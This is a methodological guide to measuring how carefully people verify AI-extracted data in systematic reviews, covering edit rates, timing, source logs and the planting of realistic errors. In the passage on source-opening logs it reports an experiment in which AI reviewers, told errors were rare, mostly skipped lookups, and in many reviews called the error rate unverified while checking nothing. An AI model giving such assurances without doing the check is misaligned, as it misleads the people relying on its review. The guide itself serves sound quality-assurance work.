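When an AI writes text instead of filling in cells, researchers often measure how much of the text people change. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports this for 919 messages that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent to patients in 2024. The clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of cases. In 43% of those, the final message kept at least a tenth of the draft by a word-matching score, and the typical message in this group matched 86% of the draft's words.

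The researchers conclude in the abstract that this "implicates safe use", but they didn't measure how many drafts contained errors or whether the clinicians caught them. Whether keeping 86% of a draft is fine or potentially dangerous depends on whether the draft is right. Distinguishing these cases requires drafts with known errors, as in the simulation that PCMed Project summarises.

One of the hospital measures, the percentage of words adjusted, compares only the lengths of the draft and the final text. If a clinician replaced a 50-word draft with 50 different words, the measure would be 0%. A review team should find out how its software counts edits, including whether changing "212 patients" to "212" counts as one.

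### Time per item

A very short time per item can show that a verifier did not check the values. If a verifier approved 40 values from a trial report in 30 seconds, and the recorded time includes all of their work on that report, they did not check those values against it. A long time is weak evidence that they did, since the verifier may have been reading the paper, answering email or struggling with a bad scan.

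*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example of how misleading time per item can be. Two analysts each receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Judged by time alone, the second analyst looks far more productive.

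To find out how short is too short, a team can time some genuine checks:

1. Pick about 30 papers like those in the review, including some short and well-organised ones.
2. Have experienced verifiers check every value against the papers, with a screen recording to confirm that they do.
3. Time them with the same software that will time the real work.
4. Set the floor below the fastest genuine check, not near the average.

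If later checks resemble the 30 in the pilot, about one in 31 will be faster than all of them, so a floor set at the fastest pilot time would produce about six false alarms in a review of 200 studies. The team can set the floor lower, or act only when the same verifier falls below it several times. To set a stricter floor, the team can time someone who already knows where every value is as they open the paper and point to each one as fast as possible. A verifier who is new to the paper is unlikely to beat that time.

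The minimum checking time should normally apply to a whole study rather than to each value. A verifier with a trial's flow diagram on the screen can properly check the number of patients in each arm within a few seconds. Some verifiers also check all 40 values first and then click "approve" 40 times in a minute, which looks like rubber-stamping when time is measured per value.

Other distortions depend on how the software runs the clock:

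- **Idle screens** make times too long. The Dutch hospital study dropped messages with more than ten minutes of reading or six minutes of writing, about 4% of messages for each limit. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, a study of professional translators, instead removed pauses of more than five minutes between logged actions. This keeps the rest of the session, but a verifier who is reading a long paper in another window makes no keystrokes either. The floor should therefore apply to the time before anyone removes pauses.
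- **Late starts** make times too short. The hospital's clock started when a clinician last opened the message, so earlier readings did not count. A verifier who studies a paper on Monday and approves the values on Tuesday could fall below the floor for the same reason.
- **Forced delays** make very short times impossible. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, kept the button for the next page inactive for ten seconds in an experiment with a chatbot. In review software, a delay like that could lift a careless verifier above the floor.
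- **Learning** makes people faster without making them less careful. The crowd workers in the emissions experiment sped up after three tables, whereas Sarti and colleagues' experienced translators did not become much faster. A drop in time over a new verifier's first few studies is no cause for alarm.

Time per item also depends on the material. In the Dutch hospital, the median time per message ranged from 111 seconds in neurology to 312 in gynaecology. A verifier assigned long papers will look slow next to a colleague assigned conference abstracts.

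Logging reading and editing time separately can reveal changes that the total conceals. When clinicians in the Dutch study kept a good part of the draft, they took longer to start replying than when they began with a blank page (53 seconds versus 34) but spent less time writing (74 versus 88). The total was almost the same, at 153 seconds compared with 157. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, likewise found longer reading times with AI drafts and no change in reply times. The extra reading time might have been spent checking the draft or just reading a second text.

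Falling times are ambiguous in the same way as falling edit rates. Lijo shows this with a model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. In his main example, a verifier needs five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that has one. Repairing it takes ten minutes, but a missed error costs 600 minutes later. Let q be the share of drafts with an error. The checking time that minimises the total cost is then

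checking time in minutes = 5 × ln(q ÷ 0.85%)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Below an error rate of 0.85%, checking costs more than it saves. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and if 1% do, it is about 50 seconds. But a verifier who believes the rate is 1% when it is really 10% will also check for 50 seconds. The verifier with the right belief lets an error through in about 0.85% of drafts, and the mistaken one in about 8.5%. The exact numbers depend on invented costs, but any team that changes models faces the same problem: a verifier may speed up because the AI is better or because they wrongly think it is.

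Direct evidence on time and accuracy is limited, and the emissions experiment gave mixed results. Rice and colleagues found no obvious relationship between how long an extraction took and how many errors it contained, but they timed the extractors, not the checkers.

### Translators' logs compared with planted errors

Sarti and colleagues compared keystroke logs with translators' detection of planted errors. In their main task, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and missing negations. Some translators saw highlights on words that were likely to be wrong. Those without highlights edited 44% of the planted errors, and those with highlights edited 60% to 63%, depending on the type of highlighting. Only one of the six translators without highlights edited the swapped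 numbers.

Overall edit rates would have been a poor guide to whether highlights helped translators catch the planted errors. Italian translators changed more of the text with highlights (12% to 16%) than without (5%), while Dutch translators changed less with highlights (9% to 11%) than without (14%). The figures for planted errors combine the two languages, so detection may not have risen in both.

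The researchers also found no clear relation between a translator's speed and how much the text had improved, as rated by other professionals. On biomedical texts, the fastest third of the translators changed 3% to 4% of the text, and the others changed 9% to 12%. A manager who saw only the logs might have suspected the fast group of skimming. With only four translators in each speed group per language, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Translators also make many edits for style, which a verifier of extracted numbers has less reason to make.

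### Whether the verifier opened the source

A log of opened documents is more direct evidence than edit rates or time per item of whether a verifier checked the data against the paper. A verifier who never opened the paper in the software and had no access to it elsewhere can't have made the comparison.

Lijo ran an experiment that shows how useful a detailed log can be, though the reviewers were AI systems (Claude Sonnet 5.5), not people. Each reviewer checked a brief with nine financial figures, and some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the original figures one line at a time, and a server counted the lookups. Reviewers caught none of the errors with no lookups allowed, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

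In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewers this, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup and no error got through. When he told them the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. In a third group, he also told the reviewers to treat the 3% as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then looked up nothing. A verifier's written assurance may be weak evidence without a supporting log.

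Across the three groups, reviewers corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line exposing it. In the 16 reviews where they missed the error, they had never looked up such a line. The lookup log would not separate catches from misses this perfectly for people checking papers, because each lookup here returned one line with the answer in it. A person who opens a 12-page PDF still has to find the right table and read the right row.

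People often skip the source even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems that cited their sources. Hover and click rates for the sources stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with students hovering over about 22% of the sources and clicking on about 12%. Some extraction tools show a short quotation from the paper beside each value, and a verifier who reads only the quotation relies on the AI to have quoted the right passage. The log should therefore distinguish viewing a quotation from opening the paper.

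Opening a source doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people visited while they answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some people always checked its answers and others never did. Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy, although consulting another AI system did. These participants had to find a good source themselves, which is harder than opening a paper the review team has supplied. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that people who saw references spent more time on the first answer and clicked more. But invalid links did not measurably lower their trust, so there was no evidence that people had noticed them.

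### Agreement between verifiers

Two verifiers who approve every value agree 100% of the time, so high agreement does not by itself show that they checked carefully. If two people as careful as Team A's verifier check the same table independently, they will agree on about 97% of values, because each sometimes catches an error that the other misses.

Seeing the same AI output can also lead people to give the same answer. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts who assigned topics to transcripts matched the AI's choices 43.9% of the time when they couldn't see those choices and 71.5% when they could. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), groups of five crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations. All five agreed on 8% of the excerpts when they worked without AI suggestions, and on 38% when the AI's labels were already filled in. Many of these labels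 were matters of judgement, so the extra agreement was not necessarily wrong, but it did not independently confirm the labels.

The effect is not always large. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled the emotions in short texts, first with the AI's labels visible and then without them. Agreement fell only slightly, while the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. This is weak evidence that showing the AI's output does no harm, because there were only two annotators and 40 texts in the first round. For a review, disagreement between verifiers is more useful than agreement. If two verifiers approve different values for the same field, at least one is wrong or the definition is unclear, and someone can check the paper to find out which.

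### Which sign to use for which job

To spot work that nobody checked, a team should start with source-opening logs and the time floor. If both suggest that a verifier never looked at a paper, the team should ask whether the verifier used a printed copy or worked outside the software. If not, somebody else should check that paper before the team uses its data.

All four signs can help a team decide where to plant errors. It might choose a verifier who made no edits in 300 values, a field where two verifiers keep disagreeing, or papers that someone approved unusually fast. It should also choose some verifiers and papers at random, because a team that audits only suspicious logs would never test a verifier like Team B's, whose edit rate looks ordinary.

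Edit rates and median times are best for following trends, provided that the team compares results for the same verifier, similar papers and the same fields, and records every change to the model, the prompt or the form. If the edit rate halves in the week a new model arrives, the team needs a new estimate of p before it can tell whether the checking has changed.

*Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes a quality programme for AI-written test questions that tracks how many questions pass with and without edits and how quickly each reviewer works. The programme may give more training to reviewers who pass every question. To measure accuracy directly, however, it periodically slips calibrated questions in among the ordinary ones.

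## Making planted errors that resemble the AI's own

A verifier's detection rate for planted errors applies to the AI's own errors only if the two kinds are about equally hard to notice, though they need not look alike in every detail. If the AI mostly leaves things out and the team plants typos, the audit will be a poor measure of how many of the AI's errors the verifier misses.

The invented figures below show how far off the result can be. In this example, the verifier catches planted and natural errors of any given type at the same rate, and only the mix of error types differs.

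| Type of error | Detection rate | Share of planted errors | Share of the AI's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered digits | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Value from the wrong cell | 75% | 40% | 25% |
| "Not reported", but the paper has it | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| **Overall detection rate** | | **70%** | **51%** |

The audit would report a 70% catch rate, although the verifier catches only about half of the AI's own errors. Planting the types of error in the same proportions as the AI makes them would fix this, as long as the errors within each type are about equally hard to catch.

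Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested assumptions of this kind on software. They took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task, and made 408 versions with one seeded error each. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran, on average, before it failed. According to *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, which summarises the experiment, both the seeded errors and the programmers' own could be arbitrarily hard to find. The summary presents this as support for the two being about equally hard. This support is fairly weak because two groups of errors can both include very hard cases and still differ on average. The experiment also measured when programs failed in tests, rather than whether a person would notice a wrong number.

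Two other assumptions failed. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so matching the types is not enough. In a review, for example, a verifier can easily see that a column holds standard errors if the heading says so, but may miss it if only a footnote does. Seeded errors also occasionally corrected real ones. This could happen in an extraction table if the AI has entered 221 for a trial of 212 people and someone swaps the last two digits to plant an error. Errors should therefore go only into values that someone has already confirmed against the paper.

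Some newer evidence suggests that made-up errors are easier to spot than realistic ones, but it comes from AI checkers, not people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. Each model judge scored pairs of notes that differed by one error, and its result was the share of pairs in which the flawed note got the lower score (guessing would give 0.5). The best of eight basic judges reached 0.939 on errors the researchers made by adding or altering content, but 0.827 on physician-curated errors from another collection. Realism may explain part of the gap, but the second collection had no transcripts to check the notes against, which could explain the gap just as well.

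### Collecting and sorting the AI's real errors

The safest guide to what an AI gets wrong is a pilot on the team's own material:

1. Run the AI on a sample of papers from the review, with the same model, prompt and form as in the real work.
2. Do an independent double extraction of the same data, without showing the extractors the AI's values, and compare the result with the AI's table.
3. For each error, note the type, how much it matters, where the right value is in the paper, and what supporting quotation the AI gave.
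4. Work out what share of the errors falls into each group, and plant errors in those proportions.

Engineers have modeled test errors on real ones for decades. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*, based theirs on records of faults in software already in use.

Corrections that verifiers made in earlier reviews are a poor substitute for the pilot because they include only the errors that somebody caught. A set of planted errors based on them would leave out the kinds that verifiers usually miss, so the measured detection rate would be too high.

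The pilot can be small. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, had each model fill in 48 fields for each of eight papers. By their counts, GPT-5.2 got 25 of the 384 fields wrong and another 31 only partly right. Together, these would provide a useful stock of 56 errors. But errors were spread unevenly across papers. Both models were fully correct in 43 of the 48 fields for one paper but only 29 for another, so a pilot with more papers and fewer fields per paper would be less affected by a single difficult paper.

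Comparing two models is not a good substitute for human extraction in the pilot, because the comparison misses any mistake they share. In 45 of GPT-5.2's 56 flawed fields, Gemini 3 Pro's answer was also wrong or incomplete.

Importance needs its own column because a verifier may check the main outcome twice and skim the country of origin. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) offers workable definitions for outcome data. A major error, such as a wrong number of patients or events, could change the result of the meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of the studies), while a minor error, such as one in rounding, is unlikely to.

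Graders should have written rules. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of details in clinical notes. Without written rules, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.66, although a different pair of models did the grading. Where those two models still disagreed, the researchers used the lower grade.

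### What language models get wrong

In most of the recent studies, missed values are the most common error. Oami and colleagues tested three models on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. Depending on the model, 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome data were values in the paper that the model had not extracted. For background information, such as study design and participants' characteristics, the share was 40% to 67%. Only 4% to 10% of the errors in outcome data were invented values.

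In one session, ChatGPT-4o made 77 errors in outcome data: 62 missing values, 11 incorrect ones, two invented ones and two other errors. A set of 20 planted errors in these proportions would have 16 false "not reported" entries, three incorrect values and one invented value or other error. Most people inventing 20 errors would probably include many more wrong numbers.

Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, found the same pattern in 20 studies on substance use and wellbeing. The model's most common error was entering "not specified" when the information was in the paper. When it entered a wrong value, it had usually taken that value from elsewhere in the paper, such as the baseline sample size instead of the follow-up sample size.

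These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the mix of errors changes as models improve. GPT-5.2's errors were mostly partly correct answers, so a planted set for a model like that needs incomplete values as well as false "not reported" entries. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes in the 32 fields for details such as author, journal and year, so planting a wrong publication year would test verifiers on a mistake neither model made. But both were fully correct in only 69% of the fields on revision surgery.

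A pilot can easily miss an error type that is rare but serious. If 1% of an AI's errors involve a wrong unit, there is about a 57% chance that a pilot sample of 56 errors will include none of that type. A team that worries about such errors can plant a few anyway, but should report them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

The table gives recipes for seven types.

| Error | Example | How to plant it |
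|---|---|---|
| Wrong arm | The control group's mean under "treatment" | Copy the value from the neighbouring column in the paper |
| Wrong time point | Baseline sample size under "follow-up" | Copy the same measure from another visit |
| Standard error given as standard deviation | 2.0 for 20.0 | Pick a paper that reports standard errors, and enter one unconverted |
| Wrong unit | 50 mg for 50 µg | Keep the number and change the unit |
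| Swapped rows | Two trials' dropout figures exchanged | Exchange one field between two similar trials |
| Invented value | A sample size found nowhere in the paper | Enter a plausible number, then search the paper to make sure it is absent |
| False "not reported" | No adverse events entered, although the text gives them | Replace the value with the AI's usual wording for missing data |

A swap puts wrong values in at least two cells, but it should count as one error, because a verifier who notices one half will probably look for the other. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the extraction table of a real review, including wrong dates, random sentences, two swapped columns and swapped rows. The swaps alone affected 40 cells. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the table, noticed none of the swaps and found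 2 of 39 errors overall. This doesn't show how people would have done, but the same kinds of errors can be planted to test human checkers.

### Reusing, editing or generating errors

The most realistic error to plant is one that the AI has already made. A team can put an error from the pilot back into the row for the same paper if the verifier has not seen the correction. It can also plant the same kind of error in the row for a different paper. For example, if the AI confused baseline with follow-up in one trial, the team can repeat that mistake for another trial with a similar table. Over several reviews, a team could build a collection of these errors, like the library of threat images that airports use to test baggage screeners.

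*Tricky²* (2026), a collection of computer programs with planted bugs, uses artificial bugs because natural AI faults, though more realistic, are too hard to collect in bulk. Review teams can collect natural errors more easily because they can run the same model on the same paper again. In Oami and colleagues' test, the models' answers for outcome data were the same across three sessions only 45% to 66% of the time. If one run gets a value right and another gets it wrong, the wrong value is a real AI error for that cell. To find these errors, someone has to check only the cells where the runs differ. Newer models may vary less from run to run, which would make this method find fewer errors.

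Editing correct values by hand is quick and gives the auditor full control over the type of error, but people are poor judges of how hard an error is to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared three kinds of software fault by running random sets of 100 tests on eight programs. One program, from the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults. On average, the tests caught 77% of these and 75% of the faults the researchers had made by mechanical rules, such as deleting a line or changing a constant. In the other seven programs, experienced engineers had written faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The tests' detection rate was on average 22 percentage points lower for these handmade faults than for the mechanical ones.

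This is weaker evidence for mechanical rules than it looks, because the people who made the handmade faults had thrown out 38% of their candidates as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard. That screening may account for much of the difference. Only one program had real faults, so the close match between 77% and 75% could be luck. It is still sensible for an auditor to write the rule down ("replace the value with the same measure at the next time point"), apply it to randomly chosen cells where it fits, and not discard an error merely because it seems too easy.

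Having a language model generate the errors is the cheapest option, but errors that look convincing individually can still make an unrealistic set. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 84% of 196 AI-written faulty programs for students' work, and rated the AI's errors as more plausible than real students' errors. But the AI mostly produced neat bugs with a single cause, whereas 28% of the real programs fell into a catch-all category. The auditor should therefore set the number of each type of error from the pilot and let the model fill in the details, rather than ask for "20 realistic extraction errors" and accept whatever mix comes back.

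*Tricky²* told the models to add exactly one bug from a fixed list, change nothing else, including the formatting, and report where the bug was. *FLAWS* (2025), which planted errors in 623 scientific papers, also required the original text and an explanation of each error. Its errors all undermine a paper's main claims. A review team could similarly restrict its planted errors to the main outcomes, but it would then learn only how well its verifiers check those outcomes.

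A weaker model is another source of errors. *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into working code, and also collected the mistakes that a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, made when writing code from scratch. In a review, an older model's extraction errors would be genuine, but they may differ in kind from the current model's. In Oami and colleagues' test of three models, for example, invented content accounted for 1% to 14% of the errors in background information, depending on the model.

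A team can test any generator by holding back some of the pilot errors and checking whether the generator produces them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a version of this test for step-by-step reasoning. At each point where a model had gone wrong, the researchers drew 10,000 artificial errors and looked for the model's actual error among them. They found nearly all of the actual errors, but that many draws can include even errors the generator rarely produces, so the probability of producing the actual error is more informative. That probability was above 15% in 70% of cases for one model, but in only 30% for another. A review team could draw 20 candidates for each cell and see how often the AI's actual error appears.

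### One row, four planted versions

Suppose a trial randomised 212 people with knee pain, 106 to exercise and 106 to usual care. Its main table gives mean pain after 12 weeks on a scale from 0 to 100, with the standard error in brackets. The mean was 34.0 (2.0) for the 100 people analysed in the exercise arm and 42.0 (2.0) for the 98 in usual care. The text mentions three serious adverse events in the exercise arm.

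The review needs standard deviations, which describe how much patients differ from one another. A standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of patients gives the standard deviation, here 2.0 × √100 = 20.0. The AI has done this conversion correctly. The auditor can make four faulty versions of the row for the exercise arm, and a verifier would see only one of them.

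| Version | Number analysed | Mean pain | Standard deviation | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 34.0 | 20.0 | 3 |
| Wrong arm | 100 | **42.0** | 20.0 | 3 |
| Standard error given as standard deviation | 100 | 34.0 | **2.0** | 3 |
| False "not reported" | 100 | 34.0 | 20.0 | **not reported** |
| Invented value | **103** | 34.0 | 20.0 | 3 |

The planted value, 42.0, comes from the wrong arm of the trial. It is in the same table and row of the paper as the correct value, one column over, so a search of the PDF will find it. If the checker missed the error, the review would no longer show the trial's 8-point benefit.

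One planted error gives the standard error, 2.0, as the standard deviation. That number is in the paper, right next to the correct mean, so the verifier has to notice its label to catch the error. Reviews commonly weight each trial by 1 divided by the squared standard error of its result. Making this mistake in one arm would roughly double the trial's weight, and making it in both would multiply the weight by 100. An AI that misreads the column heading will probably do so for both arms, so the realistic version changes both and counts as one error.

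To catch a **false "not reported"**, the verifier has to find the three events in the text. Judging by the studies above, an audit would need more of these errors than of the other three kinds combined.

An **invented value**, such as 103 for an arm of 106 people, looks reasonable but appears nowhere in the paper. Anyone who looks at the main table will see 100 instead. The auditor has to check that neighbouring cells don't reveal the error. If the form also recorded six dropouts, a verifier could work out that the number should be 100 without opening the paper.

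### The quotation beside the value

Many extraction tools show a passage from the paper next to each value. If the auditor changes the value but not the passage, the verifier may see "100 participants were analysed" beside 103. The mismatch makes the error easy to spot, so the audit ends up measuring whether verifiers compare the value with the passage on screen.

The right treatment depends on what the AI does when it makes that mistake itself, which is why the pilot should record the quotations:

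- For the wrong arm, the AI might quote the whole table row, with both means in it. The auditor can keep that quotation, because a natural error would come with the same clue.
- For the unconverted standard error, the quotation can also stay, including the label "SE" if the AI normally quotes it.
- For a false "not reported", the AI would normally have no passage to show, so the quotation has to go.
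- For the invented value, the auditor has to choose. Keeping the true quotation tests whether the verifier reads it. Changing 100 to 103 in the quotation as well tests whether the verifier goes to the paper, but it also puts a forged quotation into the review's files, and the team must remove it along with the error.

Some tools display more than a quotation. *Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which the model finds relevant passages, then explains how they answer the question before answering it. An explanation that supports 34.0 beside a value of 42.0 would reveal the planted error just as a mismatched quotation would. Page links, highlights and confidence scores also need to fit the planted value.

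### Easy errors alongside hard ones

A verifier who misses the unconverted standard error may have misread the table in the paper, or may never have opened the paper. To distinguish the two, the audit needs a few errors that anyone looking at the right page would catch, such as the invented 103. That number looks plausible on the screen, but the correct one is where any reader would look first and takes no expertise to interpret.

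An error that looks absurd by itself, such as a mean age of 430, does not serve this purpose, because a verifier can catch it without opening the paper.

Six easy errors are often enough to expose someone who is not comparing values with the paper. Suppose a person who does compare them catches 80% of easy errors, about the rate at which the crowd workers caught altered digits. If their misses are independent, that person would miss four or more of the six less than 2% of the time. A verifier who misses that many has probably not been looking at the source, or has been looking in the wrong place every time.

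The easy errors should be reported separately unless the AI makes such errors at the same rate. If a verifier catches 7 of 14 errors in the AI's natural mix and all six easy ones, the combined rate is 13 of 20, or 65%, but the better estimate for natural errors is 50%.

### Having a second person confirm each error

Changing a value does not always make it wrong. If the form's "number of participants" field doesn't specify randomised or analysed, both 212 and 198 are defensible answers for the knee trial. A verifier who accepted the planted value would be right, but the audit would record a miss.

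This problem is common in fields that call for judgement. Long and colleagues compared AI and human answers to 17 questions about each of 187 papers on AI in medical education. The answers differed in 24.2% of cases. Most of these differences (18.3% of all answers) were matters of interpretation, such as two correct answers or unequal levels of detail. The AI was inaccurate in only 1.5% of all answers, and the humans in 4.4%. Anyone who counted every disagreement as an AI error, without checking the papers, would have collected mostly answers that were not AI errors.

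The second person should therefore start by extracting the value from the paper without seeing either the original or the planted version. If their answer matches the original, they can look at the planted value and consider three things:

- whether it is wrong under the review's written definitions, and not just less detailed or differently phrased
- whether the documents that the verifier will have are enough to show that it is wrong
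- whether it is the only thing wrong in that cell and fits with the rest of the row.

The second check matters most when the right value comes from a supplement or a trial registry that the verifier may not have. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) criticises earlier experiments with planted errors for rarely establishing that anyone could detect them. Alharbi tested AI peer reviewers by planting 145 errors in 55 manuscripts, keeping the evidence against each one elsewhere in the document. If he changed an abstract's "2.25× speed-up" to 2.5×, for example, he left 2.25× in the results section. This is easier in an extraction audit because the paper itself stays unaltered.

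Researchers also normally check that each item contains only one error. If a cell contained a second error, a verifier might flag it for that one and get credit for catching the planted error. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used 42 worked solutions with planted errors, each manually verified to contain exactly one intended error.

Fox and colleagues made 126 careful attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and a panel of AI models rejected 55 of the results (44%). Usually the fact was still somewhere else in the note, or the note no longer read naturally. Almost a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. A false "not reported" in an extraction table is simpler to make, since only one cell has to change, but tables also repeat information. If the AI's notes column says "three serious adverse events, none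 related to exercise", a checker will notice that the blank next to it is wrong.

The researchers discarded every case that failed the check instead of trying to patch it. A review team that needs 40 planted errors should prepare more, perhaps 60, and replace each discarded error with one of the same type. Otherwise the types that are hardest to construct will drop out, and the audit will again test checkers on errors unlike the AI's own.

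## Placing the errors and taking them out again

The auditor should be neither a verifier nor the person who will analyse the data. The colleague who confirms each error against the paper will also know where the errors are, and can remove them if the auditor falls ill. Nobody else needs to know their positions, but the review's leader and statistician need to know that an audit is under way. Otherwise, one of them may send the table to a guideline panel or start the analysis before the errors are removed. The team decides separately what to tell the verifiers, and that choice can affect the results.

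In a team of four, everyone may be verifying the data, which leaves no one to plant the errors. Two small teams can plant errors for each other, because an outside auditor needs only the AI's table, the papers and the written definitions of the fields.

Before changing anything, the auditor saves a read-only copy of the AI's table. The auditor then starts a list with one line per error, recording the study, the field, the original value, the planted value, any quotation changed to match, the type of error, the verifier and the date. The list should be stored outside the review's shared folders, in a place that only the two people who know the positions can open. Before the checking starts, the auditor can also send the review's leader a checksum of the list, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The team can then show that nobody rewrote the list after seeing the results.

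Review software often keeps a history of changes, which can reveal the planted errors. A verifier who sees that a colleague edited a cell can suspect an error without checking the paper. The auditor should therefore plant the errors in the AI's file before loading it into the software, so that planted and untouched values are imported together.

### Drawing the positions at random

How many errors an audit needs depends on how precise the result has to be. Suppose a team has settled on 40, and four verifiers will each check 40 studies with 40 fields, or 6,400 values in all. The auditor could place the errors like this:

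1. Assign ten errors to each verifier, in the mix of types that the pilot found.
2. For each error, draw one of that verifier's studies at random, without ruling out studies already drawn.
3. List the fields in that study where this type of error would fit, and draw one. If there are none, draw another study.
4. Have the second person confirm the error, and draw again if it fails.
5. Draw a further set of cells, confirm that their values are right, and leave them unaltered.

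An auditor who picks cells by hand may favour the fields they would check most carefully themselves. Drawing cells at random avoids this bias and any regular pattern. With ten errors placed at random across 40 studies, a verifier has about a 70% chance of getting at least one study with two or more errors. A limit of one error per study would prevent this, but a verifier who worked out the rule could relax after finding a study's first error.

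The unaltered cells give a false-flag rate without anyone having to look up each flag afterwards.

### The live table, a working copy or a test set

Planting errors in the live table tests verifiers under their ordinary working conditions, including deadlines and interruptions. But it also puts false values into the review's data, and any export, backup or early analysis made before they are removed can include them.

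A separate test set, made from papers with known answers, avoids that risk. The auditor can give every verifier the same errors, which makes comparisons fairer, and can reuse the set for new staff. But people may recognise a test and behave differently. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments when a declared test sample arrives. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study of laboratories in which both missed findings and false findings were more common on disguised samples than on declared ones. A test-set result is therefore better evidence of a verifier's ability than of their usual performance.

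A working copy combines most of the advantages. The verifier receives a copy of the table containing the planted errors, presented as live work, while the clean table stays locked elsewhere. A script then transfers the verifier's corrections to the clean table, except those in the planted cells. If the transfer goes wrong, it will probably lose a genuine correction, which is bad but easier to explain than an invented number in a published review. Most teams should probably choose this arrangement if their software allows it.

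Whether the errors are planted in the live table or in a working copy, the verifier never sees the original value in a planted cell, so someone else has to check it. The two people who confirmed the planted error have already done so, and the team should record their check as the verification for that cell.

### Why the planting rate changes the result

Planting errors makes errors more common, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues first showed this prevalence effect in experiments where people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

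One reason people may miss rare targets more often is that they give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how people inspect less of each image before deciding that it contains no target. People also become less willing to call an unclear object a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to drifting attention after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

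Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested for the effect in specialists' real work. They took 100 mammograms with known answers, half showing cancer, and gave them fictitious names and records. Over nine months they added these cases to the routine screening at a large teaching hospital, where one of 14 radiologists read each case. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

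| | Ordinary clinical work | Test session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the test session, each of those 15 was visible to at least one of the six readers, and seven were found by all six. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

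Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is weakened because the setting changed along with the prevalence. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients than for a study. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since people may also concentrate harder when they know that someone will score them. Whether prevalence or motivation explains the result, an auditor who announces a session and fills it with errors can make verifiers look much better than they are on a normal day.

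Suppose an AI gets 40 of 2,000 values wrong, an error rate of 2%. Planting another 40 errors raises the rate to 4%, while planting 400 raises it to 22%. If the verifier misses 12% of errors when they are common and 30% when they are rare, a team that planted 400 would expect the verifier to miss about five of the AI's 40 errors, but in ordinary work the verifier would miss 12.

Planting errors at a low rate requires a lot of data. To plant 40 errors at one per 100 values, the team needs 4,000 values, or 100 studies with 40 fields each. If a review is smaller than this, the team can combine several reviews, over several months if necessary.

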